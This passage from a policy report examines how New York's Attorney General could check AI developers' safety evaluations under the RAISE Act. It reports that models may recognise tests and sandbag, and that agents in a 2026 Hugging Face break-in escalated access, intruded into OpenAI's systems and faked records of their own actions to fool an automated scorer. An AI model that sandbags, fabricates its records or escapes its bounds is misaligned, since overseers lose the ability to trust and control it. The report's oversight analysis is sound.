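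Checking the last claim depends most on staff expertise. According to Anthropic, the model struggled to produce original ideas, sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature, and made scientific errors that users without relevant expertise did not notice. An investigator without that expertise would presumably miss the same errors in the transcripts, and so couldn't tell whether the model had done badly or the testers had been too harsh.

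### When a model recognizes a test

All of this assumes that the model performs as well as it can and behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. A model that recognizes a test might deliberately do worse at a dangerous task or behave better than usual, so a low score would not prove that it lacks the ability.

METR saw substantial signs that GPT-5.6 Sol was reasoning about its test environment. It could see them because OpenAI had shared the model's raw chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a model writes before it answers. METR also praised OpenAI for not training the model to make that text look a certain way. If a developer penalizes a model in training for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out, which makes the text less useful as evidence.

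METR was somewhat reassured that the model's bad behavior was so easy to see. It said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ordinary testing before release can't determine whether a model has done this, because an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

An investigator could ask the developer for every transcript in which the model mentioned a test, then compare the model's scores in those runs with its scores in the others. RAD could do the search and the comparison. A difference would be a warning sign, but not proof that the model had held back, since the model may mention tests more often when a task is hard or artificial. The search would also miss any run in which the model recognized a test without writing about it.

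### Reading, re-analyzing or re-running

An enforcer can check an evaluation by reading the developer's report critically, re-analyzing its data, or running the test again. The METR and AISI posts above don't give staff numbers or costs, so the table contains rough estimates based on the scale of the work described in those posts and by Hong and colleagues.

| Check | People | Time | Computing | Access and clearance |
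|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the report | A lawyer and an experienced evaluator | 1–2 weeks | A laptop | Public documents, no clearance |
| Re-analyze the data | One or two data scientists, a software engineer and a part-time evaluator | 1–2 months | An ordinary server | Logs and transcripts under a confidentiality order, usually no clearance |
| Re-run a hacking test | Two to four engineers who have run such tests | 1–3 months if the test already exists | $5,000–$50,000 for ten long attempts | The model without safeguards and an isolated network, usually no clearance |
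| Re-run a laboratory trial | About a dozen researchers and 150 participants | About a year, including preparation | Little | A biosafety laboratory and ethics approval, with clearance if the work involves classified information |

Reading a developer's documents can expose missing sample sizes, conclusions broader than the tests support, and thresholds that changed between documents. The bureau's lawyers already compare companies' claims with their records, so they could do much of this themselves. They would be less likely to notice that a token budget was too small or that a task left out the difficult step. An outside evaluator could point out such problems in a few days, so outside help would cost less for this than for any other part of the check.

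**Re-analysis** best matches the skills the OAG has shown. A team that could sort through 22 million public comments could recalculate success rates, count missing runs and compare scores at different budgets. Reading transcripts would take longer. If an evaluation had 100 tasks with six attempts each, an engineer who spent half an hour on each of 100 randomly chosen attempts would need 50 hours. That should be enough to tell whether mislabeled attempts were common, but not to correct the score precisely.

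Anyone can recompute the laboratory trial's main result from its published figures of four successes among 77 people and five among 76, and Hong and colleagues have made their analysis code public. Developers rarely have to publish this much, so the office would probably have to subpoena the underlying data.

Re-running a developer's evaluation goes well beyond the office's website tests, because working with simulated networks and AI agents requires different skills. AISI has been building harder and harder hacking tests since 2023, and a state office could not quickly gain the same experience.

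Computing would be one of the smaller obstacles to repeating a hacking test. Ten attempts at 100 million tokens each would cost $5,000 to $50,000, at an assumed price of $5 to $50 per million tokens. A more reliable comparison of two versions, with 42 attempts each, would cost about $42,000 to $420,000. Hiring the engineers would be much harder, and so would persuading the developer to provide the model without its safeguards, or a judge to order it. METR got that kind of access to GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI agreed to it.

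The OAG could not realistically run a laboratory trial. Participants in the 2025 trial attended an average of 37 sessions each, or about 22,600 hours in total. At a hypothetical $25 an hour, their pay alone would be about $566,000. The results were published six months after the last session. A two-day planning exercise like Anthropic's would take far less of participants' time, at no more than 40 person-days for two groups of ten, but it would still need biologists to write the grading rubric.

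None of these accounts mentions a security clearance, and the laboratory trial avoided dangerous organisms. A test involving nuclear weapon design would be different, because federal law restricts that information and a state investigator can't get it with a subpoena.

The office could sometimes check a result without repeating the whole test. If a company claimed that its model could not complete an attack, an evaluator could retry that attack with better tools and a larger token budget. A single success would disprove the claim, though the claim could still be false even if every retry failed.

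## Could outside experts fill the gap, and would a New York court hear them?

Outside experts could supply most of the technical skill the OAG lacks. A New York court would probably let them explain a developer's records or point out a skipped test. It would be much less likely to admit testimony that a test score proves a model could cause a catastrophe. The office would also have to find experts who know frontier models well but don't depend on the companies that make them.

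### How the office hires an expert

An outsider can help as a consultant, a testifying expert or outside counsel. A consultant works behind the scenes, for example by telling the lawyers which logs to demand, and the developer normally doesn't learn what the consultant advised. A testifying expert gives an opinion in court, and the developer can learn the substance of that opinion before trial. Outside counsel is a private law firm that does some of the legal work.

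The contracting rules depend mainly on price. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. State Finance Law Section 112*, most state agencies need approval from the State Comptroller, who oversees the state's spending, before any contract above $50,000 takes effect. The Comptroller has 90 days to decide, plus 15 more for good cause, or longer if the agency agrees.

The New York State Comptroller also tells agencies to advertise contracts of $50,000 or more and give bidders at least 15 business days. An advertisement for an AI evaluator might alert a developer to an investigation. But an agency can ask to skip the advertisement if only one contractor can do the work, or if it has a good reason to prefer one of several. It must normally still publish a notice of the exemption, unless the Comptroller finds that the notice would hamper a law enforcement investigation.

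The OAG uses these exemptions often. SamSearch (2026), a site that copies procurement notices, lists at least four notices dated between 10 February and 17 April 2026, all for experts the office had already retained for litigation. The notices do not name the experts or the cases.

An agency can also skip advertising when it needs to act immediately, but not if the urgency comes from its own failure to plan. The OAG has known about the RAISE Act since 2025, so it might not be able to claim that it didn't foresee needing an AI expert in 2027.

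The New York State Comptroller's approval can come long after the work starts. The Comptroller approved a $61,458 expert witness contract in December 2023, two and a half years after it began and six months after it ended. A $325,000 contract with the law firm Davis Polk & Wardwell began in February 2023, and the Comptroller's *Contract Transactions* (2025) gives an approval date 13 months later. An extension raised the total to $575,000.

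Despite these delays, the OAG may not have waited years for help, because the experts may have started before the approval. But anyone who starts early risks not being paid, and a small nonprofit may be less willing to take that risk than a large law firm. The office could avoid much of this problem by signing contracts with a few experts in advance and paying them only when it needs them.

Small jobs are easier to contract out. At an assumed $400 an hour, $50,000 buys 125 hours, enough for an experienced evaluator to read a developer's report critically and suggest what to subpoena. An engineer who spent six 40-hour weeks re-analyzing test data would cost $96,000, so that contract would need approval.

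### Who could do the work

Third-party evaluators such as METR have the most relevant experience because they test frontier models themselves. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, has similar skills.

University researchers would be better at answering questions about a particular science. For example, a virologist who has never tested a language model could still say whether a planning exercise left out the hard part of growing a virus. Academics seldom have access to unreleased models, but may have fewer ties to developers.

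Security firms reconstruct break-ins from logs, and courts already know this kind of work. These firms would suit a case about an escaped agent or a late incident report. Former employees of a developer would know its tests best, but they may own shares in the company or in a competitor, and the developer could use that to attack their testimony.

### What METR could check at OpenAI

METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in shows that a small outside team can learn a lot in a short time, but that it depends heavily on the company. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, did the work with Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026.

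OpenAI gave the team about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and a copy of the message board where the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The team also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

On the first two visits the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The team noted the gaps, and OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some of the originals, found with a simple search for agents that had used the board. To check how complete these were, the team chose 100 messages at random and looked for the actions that had produced them. It concluded that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

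An OAG expert should likewise ask how the developer selected its records and then test a random sample, because a developer can answer a demand honestly and still choose records that give a misleading picture.

The team could not check several things that an enforcer would want to know:

- It couldn't run the main model to see whether it would behave the same way again. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.
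- It did not examine the agents' use of message boards in training since May, or their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI had limited the inquiry to 26 June to 13 July.
- It did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its plans to prevent another attack. The two sides had agreed to leave those out.
- It couldn't rule out that agents had altered the message board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, by which time agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it.

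The date limit would be a serious problem in a RAISE Act case about late reporting, because it left out nearly all of May and June, when OpenAI had its earliest warnings. The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so the team estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

#### AI models did most of the reading

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the team relied heavily on AI agents to read them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The team found that its reading agents made mistakes, including missing a large amount of data, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The team could not rule out that its reading agents had lied.

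This reading used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is more than three times the salary the OAG advertised for an investigations data scientist. At $400 an hour for eight-hour days, the three investigators' time at OpenAI would have cost about $58,000. If the OAG had to pay for a similar inquiry, the computing could easily cost more than the experts.

The office could reduce that cost by proving only that agents falsified records, without establishing exactly how many did. The team found evidence in at least 96 transcripts that agents had faked the record of their own actions. A human expert could verify a few clear examples and testify about those.

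The same transcripts would also help OpenAI argue that the agents hadn't undermined any real control. In the cases the team saw, the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and none of their stated reasoning was about deceiving people. They also wrongly assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts.

### Evaluators who depend on developers

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes METR and Redwood as independent research firms. They took no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI had considerable influence over what they could publish.

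OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public, except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. The team's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. It also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. The team said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the team's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

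METR needs good relationships with developers to keep doing this work. The team acknowledged that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in had affected its editing decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. A lawyer for either side would quote this unusually frank admission in court.

A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called the terms extremely restrictive and blamed OpenAI for them. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested requiring this by law after serious incidents.

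If the OAG hired the evaluator, the state would pay, the OAG's lawyers would set the scope, and the developer could not edit the findings. A judge could still keep trade secrets out of the public record. But a developer might refuse to give its next model to an evaluator who had testified against it, and for a group like METR, losing that access could outweigh any fee.

The office could reduce this problem by using the evaluator as a witness to facts. It could subpoena OpenAI for the private report, question the three investigators about what they saw, and hire an academic to give the expert opinion. OpenAI would find it awkward to call the investigators incompetent, because it invited them in and drew on their work for its own report.

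Security firms and academics can have conflicts as well. A firm may have tested models for the same developer or for a rival, and an academic laboratory may rely on free computing from one of them. The OAG should ask for a list of payments, credits and access agreements before it signs a contract, because a conflict does much more damage if it first comes out in cross-examination than if the expert has already disclosed it.

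### Could the office get at the model itself?

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says investigators conducting a full inquiry into an incident should be able to run every model involved, recreate the behavior, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. The OAG could demand some of this before suing, but would probably have to sue to get the rest.

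#### Before a lawsuit

The office could use an investigative subpoena to demand transcripts, training records, internal messages and an evaluator's private report, and to question staff under oath. A private confidentiality agreement generally would not excuse a company or witness from answering.

New York's subpoena rules also cover "other things" besides papers, so the OAG could try to demand a copy of a model's weights. It probably shouldn't, because the weights may be the company's most valuable secret, the OAG would need specialized hardware to run them, and a theft from a state server could cause the harm the Act is meant to prevent. A judge might well find the demand unreasonable.

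A subpoena also does not clearly require a company to run new experiments or let an expert run them. The office could still negotiate for testing, since a developer might prefer two days of supervised tests to handing over another million pages of documents.

#### After a lawsuit begins

Once the office has sued, rule 3120 of New York's Civil Practice Law and Rules allows it to "inspect, copy, test or photograph" documents and things that the other side controls. The office can also enter the other side's property to test a particular object or operation there. It must give at least 20 days' notice. It can serve the same kind of demand on outsiders, such as a cloud company that hosts the model.

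Those words seem broad enough to cover an AI model running on a developer's servers. Courts routinely order companies to produce electronic data, so a developer would have a weak argument that a model is neither a document nor a thing. It would do better to argue that the test would be dangerous, expensive or unnecessary, because a judge can refuse or limit a demand on those grounds.

As a sensible compromise, the state's expert could run an agreed list of tests at the developer's offices and on its hardware, and no copy of the model would leave the building. METR's visits show that outsiders can work this way, although OpenAI had agreed to the visits and the main model was not available.

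The office should ask a company to preserve the relevant model as soon as an investigation starts. Developers replace models often, and a test of a newer version may prove little about the one that caused the incident.

The office would need enough evidence from documents and witnesses to file a case before it could demand a test. It could then use the test to confirm or abandon part of the case.

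### The Frye standard

Even a good test can be used at trial only if the judge admits it. New York judges admit scientific evidence that uses a new method only if the relevant scientific field generally accepts the method as reliable. This rule comes from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 federal case about an early lie detector. Federal courts now use a different standard, under which judges assess reliability more directly.

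The leading New York cases on DNA evidence are criminal, but Aguiar and DiLeo's *An Analysis of the Frye Standard* explains that the Frye rule governs expert testimony in the state more generally, and cites a civil suit against BMW. The side offering the evidence has to show that scientists accept the method. Scientists don't have to be unanimous, but "some support" for the expert's opinion is not enough.

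#### Wesley: when nobody has had time to disagree

In *People v. Wesley* (1994), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, upheld a murder conviction in a case involving DNA evidence. The trial judge had approved the evidence in 1988, when commercial laboratories in the United States had only just begun using DNA in criminal cases. Three Court of Appeals judges thought the DNA method had already gained general acceptance by then, and two did not.

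All five agreed on how to assess this kind of evidence. The judge first asks whether scientists accept the method when performed properly, then whether the laboratory performed it properly in this case. Both affect whether the evidence is admissible. The jury weighs smaller flaws that don't make the result untrustworthy.

In *People v. Wesley*, Chief Judge Kaye wrote for the two judges who disagreed with the majority about the DNA evidence. She warned that a lack of criticism may only mean that a method is too new for anyone to have checked it. She also worried that the people vouching for the method had a commercial interest in it, that the laboratories kept their techniques secret, and that nobody had agreed on standards. These concerns apply fairly well to AI testing in 2026. But by 1994, nine years after scientists first proposed using this kind of DNA analysis to solve crimes, even Kaye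 considered it reliable.

#### Williams: software that only its maker used

In 2020 the court considered a program that New York City's medical examiner had written to interpret mixtures of several people's DNA. Prosecutors argued that the program merely combined accepted mathematics and that a panel of state experts had approved it. The trial judge had allowed the evidence without a hearing on whether scientists accepted it.

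In *People v Williams* (2020), Judge Fahey held that this was a mistake. The medical examiner was the program's only developer and user, which he called "an invitation to bias." The panel's approval was relevant but could not replace review by the wider scientific community. The conviction stood because the other evidence was overwhelming.

Fahey also gave little weight to about ten trial-court decisions that had accepted the medical examiner's technique for copying tiny amounts of DNA, because they all relied on the same doubtful ruling. Similarly, an AI evaluator could get little support from twenty system cards that cited the same test if no outsider had checked it.

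#### Wakefield: secret code with outside validation

Two years later the court accepted another DNA program, TrueAllele, although its maker kept the source code secret. The program's reliability mattered a great deal. For one sample from a murder victim's collar, the state laboratory had calculated a 1 in 1,088 chance that an unrelated person had contributed DNA. TrueAllele calculated that the defendant was 170 quintillion times more likely than an unrelated person to have contributed.

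Chief Judge DiFiore (2022), in *People v Wakefield*, relied on about 25 validation studies of a DNA analysis program. The program's creator took part in most of them, but laboratories conducted four independently. The studies used DNA from known people, so researchers could check whether the program gave the right answer. The defense called no expert at the hearing. Judge Rivera agreed that the conviction should stand, but thought the trial judge should not have admitted the results without independent access to the code.

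The defendant never got the source code, but that should not stop the OAG from demanding access to a model. The prosecutors did not have the code, and the court decided the question of access under an old criminal discovery law. In a RAISE Act suit, the developer would be a party and would hold the model. The New York Appellate Digest (2022) also noted that the court had left open whether a defendant could get such code under a protective order, which limits who may see it and how they may use it.

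### Would a capability evaluation pass?

A developer would have a strong argument that methods for testing dangerous capabilities are too unsettled for a New York court to admit expert testimony based on them. Testers don't agree on how much effort to draw out a model's capabilities is enough, or on how to score a model that cheats as often as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

Even a published test can have serious faults. ExploitGym is the hacking test OpenAI was running when its agents attacked Hugging Face. The test's creators estimate that about 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, so a model that solved every possible task might score only 60–70%.

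AI tests are also harder to validate than DNA software. A laboratory can mix samples from three known people and see whether the program identifies them, but nobody can check a prediction about mass death that way. As a useful partial check, researchers can train a model to hide a particular skill and see whether testers find it. But success would show only that the testers can detect a hidden skill, and the link between that skill and a catastrophe would still be a matter of judgment.

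The OAG could answer that many of its cases would not need a new scientific method. Fahey noted that a Frye hearing is generally unnecessary unless the theory is novel or experimental. Counting test runs is not novel, and the standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a success rate is decades old. New York courts also generally let experts testify based on their training and experience.

| What the expert would tell the court | Would Frye be an obstacle? | Likely objection |
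|---|---|---|
| The company ran 1,600 tests after promising 2,000 | Very unlikely | The logs are incomplete |
| The published success rate leaves out failed attempts | Very unlikely | The company had a good reason to exclude them |
| The model completed this attack during an inspection | Probably not | The company never released the model with those settings |
| A competent tester would have allowed more computing time | Possibly | The field has no agreed minimum |
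| The score shows that the model could help cause mass deaths | Very likely | No validated method connects the score to that harm |

The ruling on the claim about computing time is the hardest to predict. If the expert says that experienced testers normally try several budgets, a judge could treat that as testimony about professional practice. But if the expert uses a new formula to calculate how much a larger budget would have raised the score, the developer will ask for a Frye hearing, and *Williams* suggests that the developer should get one even if every part of the formula is familiar.

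For an inspection, the office would need to show that the expert used the right model and recorded the settings accurately. It would not have to prove that everyone accepts the test as a measure of risk, because a single successful attack disproves a claim that the model could not carry it out.

Expert evidence that relied on AI agents to read transcripts would be easier to challenge. In *Wakefield*, the court rejected the idea that the software was a witness, partly because people who understood the program testified and answered questions. METR's investigators could explain how they had used GPT-5.6 Sol, but they had already said it was often unreliable. The office would do better to have people check the few transcripts its case depended on.

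The Frye rule would also limit a developer's defense. If the developer offers its own low score as scientific proof that a model is safe, it has to show that its method is generally accepted. That will be difficult if it has argued that the state's nearly identical test is unscientific.

The company could instead use the score only to show that its staff sincerely believed the model was safe. That would not require the same proof, but it would settle only half of the good-faith defense.

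The rule limits only what a court may hear, so the office's lawyers could still use an unproven test during an investigation to decide which records to demand or whether to open a case. Such a test might also help the office reach a settlement, although a developer's lawyers would offer less if they expected a judge to exclude the test.

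## How much would enforcement depend on whistleblowers?

The OAG could spot a missing document or a public incident without inside help. It would depend much more on whistleblowers to learn that a developer had skipped a promised test, left out an alarming result or kept quiet about an incident that harmed nobody outside the company. The office would then have to get the records and check whether the whistleblower had understood them correctly.

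### The September 2026 alert

On 17 September 2026, James asked workers to report "dangerous" or potentially unlawful conduct in AI development (Gurrieri, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*, 2026). She addressed anyone with relevant inside knowledge and did not name a company or an investigation, according to FingerLakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

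The office could act on a tip about poor data security without waiting for January, because some of the laws it cited, such as the SHIELD Act, were already in force. But some tips about unsafe products may not describe anything illegal. In Our Town Downtown's *Prosecutors vs. AI*, James says developers "have a responsibility to ensure their products are safe", but the RAISE Act mostly requires them to publish their safety plans, follow them and be truthful.

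Workers can send tips confidentially or anonymously through the office's whistleblower portal. This is probably the portal the office launched on 2 October 2019, although some accounts describe it as new. That system lets whistleblowers send documents and exchange anonymous messages with the office, according to Orrick's *New York launches online whistleblower submission system* (2019). Maimin and McGee's *New York Attorney General's Office Launches First-in-Nation Whistleblower Portal* (2019) explains that users had to download Tor, software that hides their location, and received a code for continuing the conversation. The office particularly wanted tips about industries with "opaque" operations.

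The final text of the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, gives workers a second route by requiring DIGIT to let members of the public report critical safety incidents. DIGIT must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's, so a worker who wants the Attorney General to act would probably do better to use the portal.

The OAG does not appear to have published how many AI tips it has received since September. In 2019 it did not say whether it would report such numbers, and the November accounts of the ASSET Unit do not include any. Mondaq expected the alert to bring in more complaints, "whether well-founded or not".

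### What an insider can supply

Developers have to publish only summaries of their tests, and they can redact those. An employee may know what a summary leaves out.

| What the insider reports | Possible violation | What the office would still have to check |
|---|---|---|
| The company ran a test and did not publish the result | Misleading statement | Whether the test was sound and used the released model |
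| Someone changed a result before publication | False statement | Whether the change corrected a real mistake |
| Staff knew about an incident earlier than the company says | Late report | Whether they knew enough to start the 72 hours |
| Managers skipped a promised test | Failure to follow the framework | Whether the promise was still in force |

The insider may also know which internal tool stores the test logs and who approved the release, which would help the office write a subpoena. If a manager gave the order to drop a test only in a meeting, the office would need someone who was there.

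An insider could also alert the office sooner. OpenAI had warnings in May and June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in, and disclosed them in a report that August. An employee who saw the June alert could have told the office about it that month.

Insiders' opinions are much less useful as evidence. On 5 October 2026, former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the New York City Council about a reckless culture at the companies. According to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), the former Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon said humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI. That opinion may persuade legislators, but it doesn't identify a broken promise or a false statement. In court, an engineer could describe a test she had watched, but if she testified that its score proved a risk of mass death, she would face the same *Frye* objection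 as any other expert.

### From a tip to a subpoena

Suppose the portal receives an anonymous message in March 2027 from someone who works for a large developer that has just released a model. The developer stated in its transparency report that the model fetched a file from a protected network in 4 of 50 attempts, and its framework requires extra safeguards at 25 successes. The writer says colleagues repeated the test with better tools two weeks before the release, and the model succeeded 31 times. The writer attaches a photograph of a results page.

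A lawyer can confirm that the Act covers the company and that the report gives only the lower figure. A RAD data scientist can rule out luck, because two equally good setups would produce a gap that large less than once in a million times. Neither can tell from a photograph whether the second test was a fair one. An experienced evaluator would think of several innocent explanations:

- The testers used a different version of the model, which the company never released.
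- They told the model where the file was, to check that the test itself worked.
- The scoring program counted cheating as success.
- The "better tools" included secret information that no real attacker could get.

The evaluator would turn these into questions, such as whether the instructions mentioned the file's location and what the model's version number was. The lawyers would send the questions to the writer through the portal. The writer may know only some of this, but those answers would show whether the tip was worth pursuing.

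Good sorting matters because investigations are expensive. Suppose, hypothetically, that the office gets 60 AI tips in a year, of which six describe real violations. A reviewer with little technical knowledge might forward five of the six for investigation, along with 11 of the 54 mistaken tips, so fewer than a third of the investigations would be justified. If an evaluator's advice cut the 11 to three, five in eight would be justified. Even a few days of an evaluator's time could save the lawyers months.

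If the tip holds up, the office has to write a subpoena that doesn't expose its source. Perhaps only six people saw the second result, so a demand for "the test with 31 successes" would point straight at them. The office could instead demand the following for the four months before release:

- every run of the network test on any version of the model, with its settings, score and transcript;
- messages between the testers and the people who approved the release about which results to publish;
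- all drafts of the transparency report.

This is still far narrower than "all documents concerning testing." If the company challenged the subpoena, the office would generally have to show some factual basis for its inquiry. The tip would help, although the office would have to describe it carefully.

The office could close the matter if the logs show that the testers had revealed the file's location. If the logs instead show a fair test of the released model, the office has the score, its date and a published report that omits the score. The company's own records might then prove the case without the whistleblower having to testify.

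### Why few people may come forward

Few people at a developer know about any particular test, and each may see only part of it. A biologist might grade an alarming set of answers and never learn that another team had found a fault in the test and run it again. If she reported the answers, her tip would be sincere but wrong, so a second tip from someone on another team would be very useful.

Employees also risk a great deal by reporting. They usually sign confidentiality agreements, and much of their pay may be in shares they would forfeit if dismissed. AIWI, an organization that supports AI whistleblowers, describes a complaint linked to OpenAI's restrictive confidentiality agreements. Five US senators wrote to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the case influenced new legislation, but no agency has publicly disclosed any direct action on the complaint.

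The RAISE Act offers no reward to offset these risks. The City Council is considering a proposal to give whistleblowers a share of fines. Even 30% of the Act's maximum penalty for a first violation would be $300,000, which could be much less than a senior engineer's shares are worth.

The federal Justice Department pays some whistleblowers part of the money it recovers through forfeiture, but only for misconduct it did not already know about. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) warns companies that this encourages employees to go to the department before telling their employer. This incentive could also lead them to delay telling New York, at least when the facts suggest a federal crime.

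Location is another problem because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California, so most of the people who know about their tests presumably work outside New York. The portal accepts tips from anywhere, but protection against retaliation varies by state. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* calls California's law the "high-water mark" among the states, but still imperfect. The law's special protections for AI safety staff cover reports to California's attorney general and federal authorities, so someone who reported to New York might have to rely on more general laws.

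Existing law reduces some of these obstacles. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is a violation or a specific danger to public safety, though they must normally try to tell their employer first. Federal law also protects people who give a trade secret to a state official in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation.

Once the office has opened an investigation, it can also subpoena employees who would never volunteer information. An engineer who is afraid to send a tip may well answer truthfully under oath, but the office has to know whom to question and what to ask about.

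### The protection that lawmakers removed

An AI worker who reads older summaries of the RAISE Act could mistakenly believe that it forbids retaliation. *New York's RAISE Act* (Loring, Jones Walker, January 2026) lists such a ban among the Act's requirements. According to Whistleblower Network News, the bill as first proposed did include a ban, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation for each employee.

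The final text of the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) attributes their removal to the 2026 amendment, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says lawmakers had already removed them in an earlier amendment. The law firm Davis Polk lists their absence as a notable difference from California's law.

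Section 740 probably makes up for much of the loss for employees in New York. It does less for people at outside evaluators, because it mainly restrains a worker's own employer. If someone at an evaluator reported a developer, the developer could stop working with that evaluator. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) gives evaluation organizations as an example of groups a dedicated AI law could cover.

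### How earlier technology cases began

Insiders have started some large technology cases. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave journalists and federal regulators thousands of pages of internal documents, including research on how Instagram affected teenagers. That November a coalition of attorneys general, including James, announced an investigation of the company, by then called Meta, and cited reports of the research. New York and 32 other states sued in October 2023, accusing Meta of telling the public that its products were safe when its own research suggested otherwise. That accusation is much like the false-statement cases the RAISE Act allows.

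The case of the blood-testing company Theranos is closer to a dispute about hidden test results. In 2014 an employee, Tyler Shultz, asked New York's health department, under a false name, about how Theranos handled the tests that check a laboratory's accuracy. New York took no public action. In September 2015 another former employee, Erika Cheung, complained to the federal agency that regulates laboratories. Its inspectors arrived within days and found serious problems. In 2017 Theranos settled with Arizona's attorney general for $4.65 million. Cheung's tip worked partly because the agency could inspect the laboratory, but neither the OAG nor DIGIT has a comparable right to inspect a model.

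Many other cases began without an insider. The Associated Press, with help from Princeton researchers, reported in 2018 that Google stored people's locations after they had turned off a tracking setting. Forty states then investigated, and Google settled for $391.5 million. Uber hid a 2016 data breach for a year, until its new management disclosed it, and then paid the states $148 million. In New York, the OAG found the 1.1 million stolen logins by watching criminal forums, and its data breach cases usually start with a notice from the company.

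State action on AI has followed a similar pattern. After the 2026 security breach at OpenAI became public, a coalition of attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that they also called on it to protect employees from retaliation. Earlier, in June 2026, several states subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on user data, children's safety and advertising. The Indian Express' *US state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI* reports that New York was involved, but not what prompted the subpoena.

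These examples are not a representative sample. They may understate the role of insiders, because an office that promises confidentiality won't announce that a tip started a case. They also mostly concern harm that outsiders could see, such as stolen data or a phone that kept recording its owner's location. Outsiders wouldn't see that a developer had skipped a safety test unless something later went wrong. RAISE Act cases about developers that didn't follow their safety frameworks would therefore probably depend on insiders more than the bureau's past cases did.

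The office could rely less on whistleblowers by asking every large developer for the same records after each major release, such as a list of all the test runs behind each published score. A data scientist could compare the lists with the transparency reports and might find an omission that nobody had reported. But a developer could refuse a voluntary request, and could respond to a subpoena by arguing that the office had no reason to suspect it of anything.

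## What could other agencies and public research bodies supply?

From January 2027, DIGIT will receive incident reports and regular risk summaries from the largest developers, whether or not it suspects them of anything. Those filings are probably the most useful thing another agency could give the OAG, though DIGIT doesn't have to share them. Skilled testing is harder to get from other bodies. The British and US governments have institutes that do it, but neither is required to help New York, and the state's new research center at Binghamton has no right to see an unreleased model. Audits that other states require may become the best source of technical criticism, but Illinois's do not begin until 2028.

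### DIGIT's people and money

Governor Hochul proposed DIGIT in January 2026 for more than the RAISE Act. According to National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026), it was to coordinate the state's work on online safety, social media, chatbots, algorithmic pricing and AI-generated performers. Its staff will therefore have to divide their time between frontier models and several other subjects.

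On 21 September Hochul announced that Marc Gilman would be deputy director and the first full-time employee of the state's new AI oversight office. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, describes him as a technology lawyer who headed compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company in California, and who teaches compliance at Fordham's law school. None of the autumn's accounts names a director above him. He and the head of the ASSET Unit, the state's two most visible officials on the Act, are both lawyers who have run compliance at technology companies.

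WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported that Department of Financial Services staff with expertise in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the Act, and that more full-time staff would join DIGIT in the following weeks and months.

"Expertise in AI" could mean many things at a department that supervises banks and insurers. In the New York Governor's Office's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, the department's acting superintendent described its AI work as rules for responsible use by financial companies. Someone who has investigated break-ins at banks could understand a report about stolen model weights well but may never have tested how much a language model could help an attacker. There is no public sign so far that DIGIT employs anyone who has run a dangerous capability evaluation.

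The state could probably afford to hire a few evaluators. Its budget includes $10.4 million for computer systems and staff to implement the Act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк усиливает контроль за ИИ*, though the state had not said how many people it would hire. Three evaluators at a hypothetical $300,000 each would cost $900,000 a year before benefits, less than 9% of that sum.

The state can also recover the cost from large developers, which must pay pro rata shares of the cost of administering the Act, including indirect costs. If five companies split $10.4 million a year equally, each would pay $2.08 million, about twice the maximum penalty for a first violation. The Act doesn't specify whether the shares should be equal or depend on something like revenue.

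State pay scales may be a bigger obstacle than the budget. The fees are for "administering" the Act's obligations, which fits an evaluator who reviews incident reports at DIGIT much better than one who works on the OAG's lawsuits. It might make sense for the state to employ its evaluators at DIGIT and let the OAG consult them, even if the OAG needed them more often.

### What developers will send

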